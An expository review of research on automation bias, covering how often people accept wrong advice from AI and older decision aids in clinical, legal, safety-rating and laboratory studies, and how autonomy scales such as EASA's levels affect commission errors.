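In Skitka's simulation, about 6% of the directives were wrong, and looking at the gauges would almost certainly reveal the error. Looking was therefore worthwhile if the effort was less than about a sixteenth of the harm from a wrong response. The students thought the aid was wrong about 18% of the time, so by their own estimate checking was worth nearly three times as much effort.

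This may still fit the rational view, because the students were there for course credit. A wrong button press had almost no consequences for them, whereas a glance at the gauges took their eyes off the moving target. Ignoring the gauges may have been sensible for them, even if it would be reckless in a real cockpit.

The answer also depends on whose effort and whose harm go into the formula. A detective who doesn't request bank records saves his own time while the person he arrests bears the harm, so his neglect can be rational from his own point of view and still be indefensible.

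To test whether people rationally neglect to check or fail to pay attention, an experiment could make checking almost effortless, pay people well for catching errors, and record both what they looked at and what they noticed. If neglect is rational, commission errors should nearly disappear. If attention is the problem, a fair number should remain, many of them made by people who had the contrary evidence on the screen. Showing that people make more errors when they are busy would not separate the two explanations, because busy people have less attention to spare and also give up more other work when they check.

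The four students who opened all the readings did most of the work of checking but got no benefit from it, which seems odd if they were trying to save effort. A defender of the rational view could reply that they opened the readings because the researchers had told them to, and saved effort by thinking less about them. The pilots' responses are harder to reconcile with that view, because someone who had deliberately decided to trust the fire warning would presumably have defended that policy afterwards, but these pilots rejected it.

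### The effort of correcting an error

Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, tested the effects of effort and reward in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports, each paired with a greenhouse gas figure that an AI had supposedly extracted. The researchers had written these figures themselves and made some of them wrong. Workers marked each figure as correct or incorrect, and half also had to enter the right value for any they marked incorrect.

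Workers who had to supply a value made fewer corrections and accepted more wrong figures. The rational view predicts this, since rejecting the AI's figure now took more effort than accepting it. But their overall accuracy did not fall. It was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared in an analysis that controlled for the workers' characteristics. The extra step also made people less likely to "correct" figures that were already right. Some may have looked for a better value, failed to find one and reconsidered, which is a better reason to accept the AI's figure than saving effort.

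Offering half of the workers a £0.75 bonus for accuracy in the top 10% had no clear effect on their accuracy. On the rational view, people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, so a bonus should encourage more careful checking. But this bonus was small and most workers had no chance of winning it, so the result is only weak evidence against that view.

Attitudes to AI predicted performance better than age, sex or ethnicity did. Workers with a favourable view of AI accepted more wrong figures than sceptics did, but sceptics rejected more of the correct figures. Beck and colleagues measured these attitudes a week before the task, so the task can't have influenced them, as it could have influenced the opinions in Skitka's questionnaire. However, fewer than half of the workers had completed the attitude survey.

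Workers treated the last seven suggestions the same way whether the first three had all been right or all been wrong. That seems to conflict with the spacecraft experiment, where a single early failure had a lasting effect. Feedback may explain the difference. A wrong repair left the spacecraft's warning light on, so students learned that the aid had failed, whereas a worker who overlooked a wrong emissions figure apparently had no way of finding out.

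These results suggest that both explanations are partly right. Effort and expected benefit probably explain much of why people skip checks, while lapses of attention better explain why they miss evidence they have already opened.

### What fluent text changes

The aid in Skitka's study gave short directives, and the evidence against them was on separate gauges. A current AI aid can write several paragraphs that include a conclusion, supporting facts and an argument connecting them. This probably makes commission errors more likely by all three routes.

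Suppose the doctor prescribing an aminoglycoside now reads in the aid's output that the patient's kidney function is normal and the standard dose is therefore appropriate. She may feel that she has checked the kidneys when she has only read the aid's description of them. If she does open the blood test, she expects a normal result and may misread an abnormal one as normal. If she notices that the result is abnormal, the aid's explanation, unlike a dose shown alone, may have given her a plausible reason to disregard it, for example that the patient was dehydrated when the sample was taken.

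Fluency also removes a useful warning sign. When a colleague's writing is clumsy or confused, they often have not understood the problem, but an AI can be wrong in clear prose. The reader then needs knowledge of the subject to detect errors in the content.

The emissions experiment shows how large that difference can be. Its suggestions were single figures, so it did not test fluent text, but the researchers modelled the errors on ones that language models had made with similar tables. Workers caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of those where the figure came from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of the errors that required them to understand the rules for what counts as a company's emissions, even though the rules were on the screen the whole time. There were only a few tables of each kind, so the percentages may partly depend on which tables were used.

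## How often people accept wrong output from current AI

In experiments published since 2025, the share of an AI's wrong outputs that people accepted ranged from under 10% to nearly 90%. Much of that spread comes from how researchers set up the experiments. Some participants could have answered without the AI while others could only guess, some committed to an answer before seeing the AI's, and researchers measured different things. Each figure needs to be compared with how often similar people get the same cases wrong without AI.

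### Questions people could barely answer alone

The highest figures come from *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026). In five experiments with 3,132 participants, the researchers asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. Participants could always decline to answer. So that the AI would be wrong, the researchers chose details that few people write about online and used a language model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got almost all of them wrong.

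In the first experiment, participants without AI declined 36% of the questions, and those who could ask the AI declined 6%. The AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so the researchers ran the experiment again with 310 people and wrong answers generated in advance. This time participants declined 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it, the widest gap in the series. In the later experiments, people without AI declined between 17% and 41% of the questions, and people with it declined between 1% and 8%. It made little difference whether participants had to ask for the advice or saw it automatically.

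A second experiment also measured accuracy and confidence, in 812 participants. When no money was at stake, correct answers fell from 28% without AI to 10% with it, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. Wrong answers rose from a little over half of the questions to nearly nine in ten. Most of the wrong answers given with AI would therefore probably have occurred without it, although fewer people would have felt sure of them.

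Some participants gained ten cents for each correct answer, lost ten cents for each wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the third experiment, which reminded them of this before every question, those with access to the AI asked it less often (4.53 times out of six, down from 5.27) and declined 8% of the questions instead of 2%. People without AI declined 41% under the same payments. The payments made people more careful, as the rational view of checking predicts, but those with AI still declined far fewer questions than those without it.

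One could still defend the decision to answer as rational, because under these payments answering is worthwhile whenever the chance of being right is above 50%. In the second experiment, participants who had both AI and money at stake reported an average confidence of 73.5. If they meant that as a percentage, answering was a good bet given what they believed. On this view, their mistake was believing the AI, and they had little reason to suspect that someone had chosen the questions to make it fail.

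Many of these answers are not strictly commission errors, because participants who had forgotten the film had nothing to check the AI against. They are more like the arrest made on a face match alone, since participants could have declined to answer.

### Checking work that contains errors

People who review AI output for safety usually have something to check. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026), Shi, Christ and colleagues collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 items. Raters decided, for example, whether an AI agent's plan was dangerous, whether a model was being deceptive or what the right answer to a factual question was. At least three people rated each item in each condition, and their most common answer counted as the group's.

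In one condition, raters saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Claude Sonnet, in random order and with a short rationale for each. On items that Sonnet got wrong on its own, accuracy was 36.7% for groups without help and 20.6% for groups with it. In another condition, Google's Gemini split each task into parts and filled in its high-confidence answers. On the items Gemini got wrong, accuracy was 36.2% without help and 21.8% with it.

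These figures only approximate acceptance rates. Groups without help were wrong on 63% of the items Sonnet got wrong, so the difference associated with Sonnet's help is about 16 percentage points. Shi and colleagues describe the comparison as observational, so something other than the help may explain part of the gap. Sonnet's wrong answers also come from a separate run, so raters may not have seen them.

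When Sonnet's top candidate was wrong but another answer on the list was right, only 11% of raters who chose from the list picked the right answer on a set of questions about lying, and 16% did on a set about values and emotional judgement. Picking at random from three answers would have done better. The raters didn't know which candidate Sonnet preferred, so they can't have been deferring to its ranking. Either Sonnet's rationale for the wrong answer was more persuasive, or people and models find the same wrong answers plausible.

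Overall accuracy hardly moved, from 62.5% without help to 61.7% with Sonnet's, because two large effects cancelled out. Sonnet was wrong on about 35% of the items, where groups lost 16 points, and right on 65%, where they gained 7.3:

(0.653 × 7.3) − (0.347 × 16.1) ≈ 4.8 − 5.6 = −0.8 points

With Gemini's help, the same calculation gives a gain of about two points. An organisation that tracked only average accuracy would conclude that Gemini made its reviewers slightly better, even though they caught far fewer of Gemini's mistakes. The gain isn't worth it if the reviewers are there to catch those mistakes. On detailed plans that were unsafe, for example, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's help and to 84.9% with Gemini's.

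An earlier study from an overlapping team found no such loss. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, showed people the two most likely answers from OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, each with an explanation. Human accuracy rose by 17.4 points when the model was right and by 5.3 points when it was wrong, though the second increase was not statistically significant. But the study used this method only on the 122 test questions where the model had low confidence, which mostly excluded the confident errors that worry Shi and colleagues. People without help got only 28.4% of these questions right, so they had few correct answers to lose. The model's explanations for wrong answers may also be less convincing when its confidence is low.

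### Doctors with faulty advice

Doctors are a harder test of whether people accept wrong output, since they have relevant training and can reason about a case themselves. Qazi and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, ran a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o if they wished. Half of the doctors got the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations.

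Doctors given unchanged AI advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given faulty advice scored 73.3%, an adjusted difference of 14 points. Their top diagnosis was right in 90.5% of cases with unchanged advice and 76.1% with faulty advice.

These scores average over all six cases, including the three where both groups got good advice. If the groups did equally well on those, the whole gap comes from the three with faulty advice, and the second group's top diagnosis was right in about 62% of them. This rough inference suggests that the doctors resisted faulty advice more often than they followed it. However, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants consulted ChatGPT, so some never saw the faulty advice, and the effect on those who read it was probably larger than the average.

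Qazi's trial had no group working without AI, so part of the gap could come from the lack of good advice rather than from bad advice. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a trial by Goh and colleagues that gives some reason to think this part is small. In that trial, 50 doctors diagnosed written cases with or without GPT-4. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, although GPT-4 alone scored 92%. If good advice adds so little, the errors probably caused most of the harm in Qazi's trial. But Goh's trial used different doctors and cases, and its result doesn't rule out a moderate benefit from good advice.

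Goh's result also illustrates that doctors often fail to use correct output. The pathologists in the study by Rosbach and colleagues were similarly reluctant to change their assessments. The AI misled them in 38 assessments and corrected them in only 29. Qazi's team planted errors, but Rosbach and colleagues used a working AI that was highly accurate on about half of the images and made substantial errors of its own on the rest.

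Counting only the estimates that crossed the 25% threshold understates the AI's influence on the experts. In a statistical model of their final estimates, the AI's estimate had a weight of 0.44 and the expert's own earlier estimate had a weight of 0.55. An expert who first put the share of tumour cells at 60% and then saw an AI estimate of 40% would therefore end up near 50%. That change would not be among the 38, because all three estimates are above 25%. The AI's estimate had less influence when it was worse than the expert's own, but it still had some.

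Rosbach and colleagues also gave the experts a ten-second countdown on half of the images. The experts made 19 misled assessments with the countdown and 19 without it. Those made under time pressure were off by an average of 27.8 percentage points, compared with 19.4 for the others, a difference that would not show up in a count of errors.

### Mammograms in the laboratory and in a screening programme

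Some of the most alarming figures come from a 2023 mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. Radiologists sorted the images into the standard categories of suspicion for breast cancer, with suggestions they were told came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the AI, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
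|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The table compares wrong advice with correct advice, so it doesn't show how the radiologists would have done alone. Still, inexperienced readers would be unlikely to get four out of five mammograms wrong without help.

Commission error rates were already high with older decision support software. In a 2017 experiment, Lyell and colleagues had 120 senior medical students prescribe drugs using electronic prescribing software that sometimes raised false alerts. The students made commission errors by accepting those alerts in about 66% of the simple scenarios and 52% of the complex ones.

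Despite results like these, AI improved breast screening in a large Swedish trial. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported reading or to standard reading by two radiologists. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 in the standard group, and did 44% less reading. In the final results, published by Gommers and colleagues in January 2026, screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers and standard screening caught 73.8%. Both correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer, so the extra detections did not come with more false alarms.

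Both results can be true because Dratsch measured what happens when the AI is wrong, while the Swedish trial measured the total effect of an AI that is usually right. With 30% of the suggestions wrong, as in Dratsch's 40 test cases, the very experienced radiologists in the table would be right about 71% of the time overall. If only 2% were wrong and the radiologists behaved the same way, they would be right about 82% of the time. If, for illustration, they would be right 78% of the time without AI, then the AI would make them less accurate at the 30% error rate and more accurate at the 2% rate, even though they were equally bad at spotting its mistakes.

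The form of the output probably matters too. Dratsch's supposed AI gave a verdict on the whole mammogram. *Augmentation or erosion?* suggests that AI helps most when it points to a particular finding, because a radiologist can easily check the marked area.

The radiologists in the Swedish study may still have made commission errors. Nearly a fifth of the cancers in the AI group came to light between screenings. Some of these may have been visible on a mammogram that the AI rated as low risk and the radiologist then passed, but the overall figures don't show how many. In a small eye-tracking study included in the same review, ten British breast-screening readers detected 71% of a set of cancers without AI, but only 39% of the same cancers when they used an AI that failed to mark them. Those misses were omission errors, though, and the researchers had deliberately included many cases that the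 AI missed.

### Experts, cadets and officials

Experience gave some protection in Dratsch's experiment and in Rosbach's, where more experienced pathologists relied less on the AI. *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a language model's suggestions improved the diagnoses of less experienced doctors but not those of specialists. Biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. A specialist who already knows the answer has less to gain from good advice and is probably harder to mislead.

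The lowest recent figures come from a study that included military cadets. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point with 702 members of the public of similar age and education. Participants used an aircraft's wings and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They then got advice from an AI or a human analyst and could change their answer. In the easier rounds, where the picture showed enough to check the advice, cadets switched to an AI's wrong answer in 3.9% of trials and the public in 9.0%, including trials where the AI was right. Among only the trials with wrong advice, the adjusted figures were 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

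These figures count only people who changed their answer, so they are not acceptance rates either. A cadet who misidentified the aircraft and kept that answer when the AI gave the same one would have accepted a wrong output without being counted in the 8.3%. A similar problem affects the finding that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials. The number of trials analysed matches all the easy rounds with AI advice, including those where the AI confirmed the participant's answer. Since "following" advice meant switching to it, participants who were right from the start and kept their answer seem to have been counted as rejecting correct advice.

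The cadets were also much better at the task. In practice rounds, they identified 77% of the aircraft correctly. The public identified 52%, barely better than guessing, so they had good reason to take advice. Kahn and colleagues still found a difference after adjusting for practice scores, and they think military education may explain it. But the cadets took the survey in 2025 and the public in 2022, and the public came from nine countries, so the difference could have other causes.

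Some of the evidence against automation bias comes from studies of a slightly different question, whether people trust a machine more than a person. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc ran three experiments in the Netherlands, one of them with 1,345 civil servants, and found that participants were no more likely to follow an algorithm's prediction than the same prediction from a human expert. The civil servants may have been wary because they took part shortly after a childcare benefits scandal in which an algorithm had discriminated against families. Goulas and colleagues report in *PNAS Nexus* that experts intervened more when output was labelled as AI. The West Point cadets switched about as often for a human analyst as for an AI.

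This is good evidence that people don't defer more to machines than to other people, at least in these settings. But people who follow wrong advice from humans and AI equally often can still make many errors with both. *Augmentation or erosion?* cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

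Researchers haven't settled how well expertise protects people from accepting wrong AI output. Ziadeh and Knoche (2025), in *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, found that even studies of AI tools with similar roles reached conflicting conclusions about whether domain experts show automation bias. They attribute the conflict to vague task descriptions and too little testing with the tools' intended users. The studies above suggest that experts are harder to mislead when they can form a confident answer of their own, but that many still follow bad advice in difficult cases.

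### Invented court citations

Outside the laboratory, the clearest commission errors involve lawyers who file documents citing court decisions that an AI made up. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a 2023 New York case, a lawyer submitted a brief with several such decisions from ChatGPT. He had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and the reply was yes. Unlike that reply, a search of a legal database would have been independent evidence. The judge imposed a $5,000 penalty.

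A lawyer who files invented cases risks being fined, losing clients and damaging their reputation. Incidents like this suggest that people accept wrong output even when they have something to lose, and not only in experiments where nothing is at stake.

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions that deal with material invented by AI. It held more than 500 cases by the end of 2025 and has kept growing. Many involve people representing themselves, who may not know how to check a citation.

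It would be a mistake to treat this count as a rate. A case enters the database only if an AI invents something, the person filing it fails to catch it, someone else notices and a court says so in a decision that Charlotin can find. Roughly:

recorded cases = filings written with AI × share containing an invention × share of those the filer fails to catch × share that a court notices and records

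The same number of recorded cases can result from very different rates of accepting wrong output. Suppose people wrote 100,000 filings with AI, 10% contained invented material, filers missed it in 10% of those, and courts recorded half of the ones filers missed. That makes 500 cases. A million filings would also produce 500 cases if 1% contained invented material, filers missed it in half of those, and courts recorded a tenth of the ones filers missed. The acceptance rate is five times as high in the second example. Growth in the database could likewise mean that lawyers are becoming more careless, that more of them use AI, or that judges check for inventions more often.

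To get a rate, someone would have to take a random sample of filings, find out which ones people wrote with AI, and check every citation. This would still miss the made-up citations that lawyers caught before filing, so it would measure commission errors per filing and not the acceptance rate.

### Error rates far above those in use

The headline figures from these experiments are hard to apply to everyday use because the experiments contain so many errors. Errors are rare in a useful product, so researchers have to supply many of them to observe how people respond in a short session.

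| Study | Share of outputs that were wrong | Where the errors came from |
|---|---|---|
| Marcoccia and colleagues | Nearly all | Questions chosen to defeat the AI |
| Qazi and colleagues, faulty-advice group | 50% | Planted |
| Kahn and colleagues | About 50% | Assigned at random |
| Rosbach and colleagues | About half had substantial errors | A working AI |
| Shi and colleagues | About 35% | Sonnet alone, on items chosen to be hard for models |
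| Dratsch and colleagues | 30%, after ten correct suggestions | Planted |
| Skitka | 6% | Planted |

*Augmentation or erosion?* notes that the AI in Dratsch's study made errors far more often than systems in clinical use do. This raises the number of commission errors per case, but it could lower the share of wrong suggestions that people accept. Someone who sees an AI fail every third time has good reason to start checking, and one early failure made the students in the spacecraft simulation more careful for the rest of the session. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more commission errors when automation was constantly accurate than when its accuracy varied. Radiologists who have seen a thousand good suggestions in a row may therefore accept a larger share of the bad ones than the radiologists in Dratsch's study did.

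The lower error rate would probably still matter more than the higher acceptance rate. If 30% of outputs are wrong and people accept 55% of those, they make 16.5 commission errors per 100 cases. If 2% are wrong and people accept 80% of those, they make 1.6, about a tenth as many.

The other large gap is long-term use. These studies vary who gets the advice, whether it is right, how it appears on the screen, how long people have and whether they are rewarded for accuracy. But participants used the AI for only minutes or hours, on cases that researchers had chosen, and none of them had to live with the outcome. The studies therefore can't show habits that form over months of good advice. The doctors in Qazi's study also used ChatGPT-4o, which makes more mistakes than the models of late 2026. The mistakes that newer models still make are probably harder to spot, and workers checking emissions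 figures usually missed subtle errors.

Planting errors in the care of real patients would be unethical, so field estimates will have to come from AI systems' own mistakes. A screening programme could review cancers that surfaced between screenings, check what the AI had reported on the earlier scans, and have independent radiologists judge whether the tumours were already visible. Comparing the visible tumours that the AI had missed with the AI errors that the original radiologists had corrected would show how often radiologists accept wrong output when errors are as frequent as they are in a product in actual use.

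## Scales that rank how much authority a machine has

In most of these experiments, a machine gave advice and a person decided what to do. Other machines carry out their own recommendations once a person agrees, and some act without approval. Researchers and regulators rank machines on scales by how much they do alone. A machine's rank matters for commission errors because it largely determines what an operator has to do, or fail to do, for a wrong output to take effect.

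### Ten levels, from no help to no say

The best-known scale comes from a report on remotely controlled undersea vehicles by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. In the version that people usually quote today, it has ten levels:

1. The person does everything without the computer's help.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows them down to a few.
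4. It recommends one.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto the action and then goes ahead.
7. It acts and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts and tells the person only if asked.
9. It acts and determines for itself whether to tell the person.
10. It decides and acts without involving the person at all.

The scale covers choosing and carrying out an action, so it captures little of the work that comes before, such as interpreting data. Software that only displays blood test results and software that interprets them both sit at level 1 if neither suggests a treatment, even though either can mislead a doctor.

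*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides a task into four stages: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Each stage has its own level of automation. For example, a hospital's software might collect test results with no human involvement (a high level), flag some of the abnormal ones and suggest a few possible doses (middling levels), and leave the ordering entirely to the doctor (the lowest level).

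Designers often still want a single number. In 2010 Christopher Wickens and colleagues proposed the degree of automation, which rises when a machine reaches a higher level within a stage or takes over a later stage. In an example from Manzey and colleagues, an alarm that names the problem has a higher degree of automation than one that only signals that something is wrong, and a system that also advises on the response ranks above both. They built three aids with increasing degrees of automation for their simulated spacecraft. The first gave a diagnosis, the second added a list of repairs, and the third also made the repairs once the student confirmed.

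Those three are easy to rank because each does everything the previous one does and more. Other pairs have no obvious order. For example, software that reads a scan and gives a verdict does more of the analysis but less of the action than a dispensing machine that fills whatever prescription a doctor writes. The definition provides no way to weigh analysis against action.

### EASA's levels

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has written a scale specifically for AI. It turns on how much authority people keep. A paper that EASA (2026) prepared for a conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities in September gives four levels:

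- At Level 0, the AI gathers and analyses information without interacting directly with the end user and without any link to a decision.
- At Level 1, it helps a person gather information, analyse it or decide.
- At Level 2, it makes decisions or takes actions automatically under human oversight.
- At Level 3, it operates with little or no human intervention in real time.

EASA also published draft guidance in June 2026 that covers Level 3 for the first time. When EASA (2026) opened the draft for comment, it said the end user in Level 3 operations may be at a remote location or not present at all. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a summary of the draft's opening chapters, at Level 2 a person can override the AI at any moment. At Level 3A, a person safeguards the AI remotely and can step in when it raises an alert, and at Level 3B no human is involved.

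An earlier version divided Level 3 differently. Aviation Week's *Certifying Artificial Intelligence Is Key To Automating Air Mobility* describes 3A as a system that a person can override and 3B as one that a person cannot. The newer wording, at least in the summary, puts more weight on whether a person is present. That seems the better test for commission errors, since an override is useful only if someone is there to use it.

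According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, EASA's proposed rules classify AI by level of authority and use safety impact as an additional criterion. EASA also wants scrutiny to depend on how much people rely on a tool. A tool may not need formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it does if people rely on unverified output in safety-related work. This is sensible as long as the verification happens. Otherwise, a tool could escape scrutiny because of checks that are mostly a formality, much as the students opened readings without taking them in.

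### Five roles for the user of an agent

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) ranks AI agents, which plan and carry out several steps themselves, by the role left to the user. In its example, a user asks an agent for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | How the user can intervene |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Suggests searches, summaries and code while the user runs the project | Decides everything; the agent acts only when asked or approved |
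| 2 | Collaborator | Drafts a plan and shares the work | Edits the plan or the results, or takes over a task at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Plans and does the work, asking for the user's views along the way | Pauses the agent and requests changes, but may not be able to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it is stuck or reaches a consequential action | Supplies a password, or approves or rejects the action |
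| 5 | Observer | Does everything, working around any obstacles | Reads the logs or switches the agent off |

"Operator" has a narrower meaning here than in automation research, where an operator is anyone who can still reject the machine's output. Users at the first four levels are all operators in that wider sense.

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which a developer designs an agent to work without user involvement. They treat it as separate from the agent's capability and the number of tools it has. An agent that can only use a calculator may run all day unsupervised, while a powerful one with many tools may have to ask before every step. A developer can therefore lower an agent's level of autonomy without making it less capable. Feng and colleagues suggest measuring that level by the least user involvement an agent needs to reach a given success rate. However, this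 seems to measure how much help the agent needs rather than how much its design lets the user intervene.

### The same wrong dose at six steps

The practical difference between levels is easiest to see when the machine makes the same mistake at each one. Suppose the patient who needs an aminoglycoside had healthy kidneys last year but has kidney disease now. The new blood test is in the record, but at every level the aid uses last year's test and points towards the standard dose, which is too high.

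| What the aid does | Level on the ten-level scale | What the doctor must do for the error to take effect | What must happen to stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displays last year's result as the current one | 1 | Interpret the result, choose the standard dose and order it | She notices the date, finds the new test or orders nothing |
| States that the kidneys are healthy | 1 | Choose the standard dose and order it | She doubts the statement and checks it, or orders nothing |
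| Recommends the standard dose | 4 | Enter the order | She orders a lower dose or nothing |
| Prepares the order and sends it if she approves | 5 | Click "approve" | She declines or does nothing |
| Sends the order after ten minutes unless she cancels it | 6 | Nothing | She cancels it in time |
| Sends the order and tells her afterwards | 7 | Nothing | Someone intercepts the order before the patient gets the drug |

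Over the first four steps, the doctor's part shrinks from medical reasoning to a click. When she works out the dose herself, she has to think about the patient's kidneys, and she may remember that the patient has been ill. A recommendation lets her skip that reasoning. Holmberg, Riveiro and Ziemke argue in *How do Levels of Automation in AI-Assisted Decision-Making Influence Cognitive Engagement?* that designers often automate people's reasoning when they mean to support it. A tool that recommends a dose has already done the analysis separately, so the doctor has to reason backwards from its answer to make sense of it. The tool does nearly all of the analysis, though it looks like mere support because she makes the final decision.

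Moving from recommendation to approval changes less than it might seem to, because in both cases the doctor sees a proposed dose and has to act before anything happens. But clicking a button to approve the dose makes slips easier and takes away most of the few seconds in which she might reconsider while typing an order.

### From consent to veto

A bigger change comes between the fourth and fifth steps, where the aid no longer needs the doctor's consent and she can only veto its orders. When she is called away to an emergency, a wrong order waits if it needs her approval but goes through if she has to cancel it.

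The size of this effect is simple to calculate if her behaviour stays the same. Let *r* be the share of proposed orders that she reads, and *q* the share of wrong orders she rejects among those she reads. Then:

wrong orders that take effect under consent = *r* × (1 − *q*)

wrong orders that take effect under veto = 1 − *r* × *q*

The difference is 1 − *r*, the share of orders she doesn't read. If she reads 80% of the orders and rejects half of the wrong ones she reads, 40% of the wrong orders take effect under consent and 60% under veto. Her judgement is no worse under veto, and the extra 20% are wrong orders she didn't read.

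A veto has an advantage too, because unread orders are mostly correct. Suppose the aid prepares 2,000 orders and 100 of them are wrong. With the same doctor, switching from consent to veto lets through 20 more wrong orders, but also 380 correct ones that would otherwise have waited. If she would eventually have approved all of those correct orders, the switch is worthwhile when a wrong dose does less than 19 times as much harm as a delay. It probably isn't worthwhile for a drug that can damage hearing when the delay is an hour, but it might be for an emergency treatment that has to be given within minutes.

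Whether the doctor's silence is a commission error depends on why she was silent. If she read the notice and let the ten minutes run out without checking the blood test, she accepted the wrong order just as if she had clicked "approve". If she never saw the notice because she was in an operating theatre, it is hard to say that she accepted anything, but the software will record both cases the same way. A hospital that counts every order she didn't cancel as accepted will overstate her commission errors, unless it also records which notices she opened. Nuclear reliability analysts would call both cases omissions.

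A user's approval is a safeguard only if the user might refuse. Feng and colleagues make this point about companies' safety tests, which may treat an agent that earns money entirely on its own as more dangerous than one that needs a user's approval. They argue that the risks are similar if the user can approve with a simple click. They leave open how to keep users from approving without checking, and how an agent can reliably tell which actions are consequential enough to ask about. The second problem may be worse, because if an agent wrongly classes a dose change as routine, even a careful doctor gets no chance to refuse it.

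### Where nobody accepts anything

At the sixth step, the doctor learns of the order after the aid has sent it. If the patient received the first dose before the message reached her, she can't have made a commission error with that dose. But if she reads the message today, she can still cancel the dose due tomorrow. When an action is repeated, reporting afterwards works much like a veto on every instance after the first.

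The pharmacist who supplies the drug and the nurse who injects it can also question the order and may be able to stop the first dose, so either could make a commission error in the doctor's place. The machine has full authority only if it controls every step from the order to the dose, for instance if the order goes straight to an infusion pump.

At the top of the scale, no person accepts or rejects the machine's output, so a commission error in the strict sense is no longer possible. Wrong doses still occur, and there may be more of them. In the invented example, the operator accepted three of the aid's five wrong outputs. Removing her would cut commission errors from three to zero but raise the number of errors that take effect from three to five. A hospital that judged its safety by commission errors alone would mistake this change for a complete success.

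The observer in Feng's scheme is a borderline case of uncritical acceptance. If the agent orders a wrong dose for one patient, she can see it in the log, but her only control is an off-switch that stops all of the agent's work. Using it might halt the orders for a whole ward. If she leaves the agent running, she has in some sense accepted the wrong dose, but it seems wrong to call this uncritical, because she has also made a judgement about everyone else's treatment.

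Human operators can also be absent at levels well below the top of a scale. Feng and colleagues allow an agent's user to be another AI, as when a chatbot consults a specialised medical agent. That agent could be at Level 1, acting only when the chatbot asks, and a wrong dose could still reach a patient through the two machines without any human seeing it. According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA's draft includes something similar for Level 3, an independent oversight system that does the job of a watchful human. If that system approves a wrong action, the error resembles a commission error in every way except that no person made it.

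### Whether a single scale makes sense

Critics object that a single scale combines several separate things into one ranking. The ten levels mix how many options the person sees, whose permission an action needs, and what the person is told afterwards. These can vary independently. For example, a machine could act without permission and still send a full report every time, while another could ask permission but show only one option.

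In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, Jamieson and Skraaning cite a 2013 report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which found that several airlines had begun with policies that defined fixed levels of cockpit automation. With experience, some concluded that the policies assumed "a linear hierarchy that does not exist". Pilots switch on the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other functions independently and in different combinations, so these airlines dropped the levels and let pilots choose the combination that suited the situation. At a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, a speaker who had reviewed two of these automation scales with colleagues over several meetings asked whether anyone present found the idea useful, and nobody said yes.

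Jamieson and Skraaning were replying to David Kaber, a researcher who had helped develop such scales. Kaber concedes that experiments on the scales have produced inconsistent results, but defends them as useful and the best that researchers can currently offer designers. He wants to make them more detailed, and he points out that SAE, an engineering standards body, adopted levels for self-driving cars. Jamieson and Skraaning answer that a scale that predicts poorly is not very useful, and that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep a faulty idea. They add that SAE's scale leaves out automatic emergency braking and lane-keeping assistance, even though both help control the car.

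Another possible defence is to use several scales, for example one for each stage of a task. This would handle the cockpit better, but Jamieson and Skraaning worry that researchers would end up describing one situation at a time instead of making general predictions. Their concern is reasonable, because four stages with ten levels each allow 10,000 combinations, far more than anyone could test.

The critics seem right that a system's level is a poor summary of what it does. An agent at Feng's Level 4 may ask before it uses a password but choose and download a dataset without asking. The scales also don't match each other well. An aid that sends orders unless the doctor cancels them fits EASA's Level 2, but it falls between Feng's approver, who has to say yes, and Feng's observer, who can only switch everything off.

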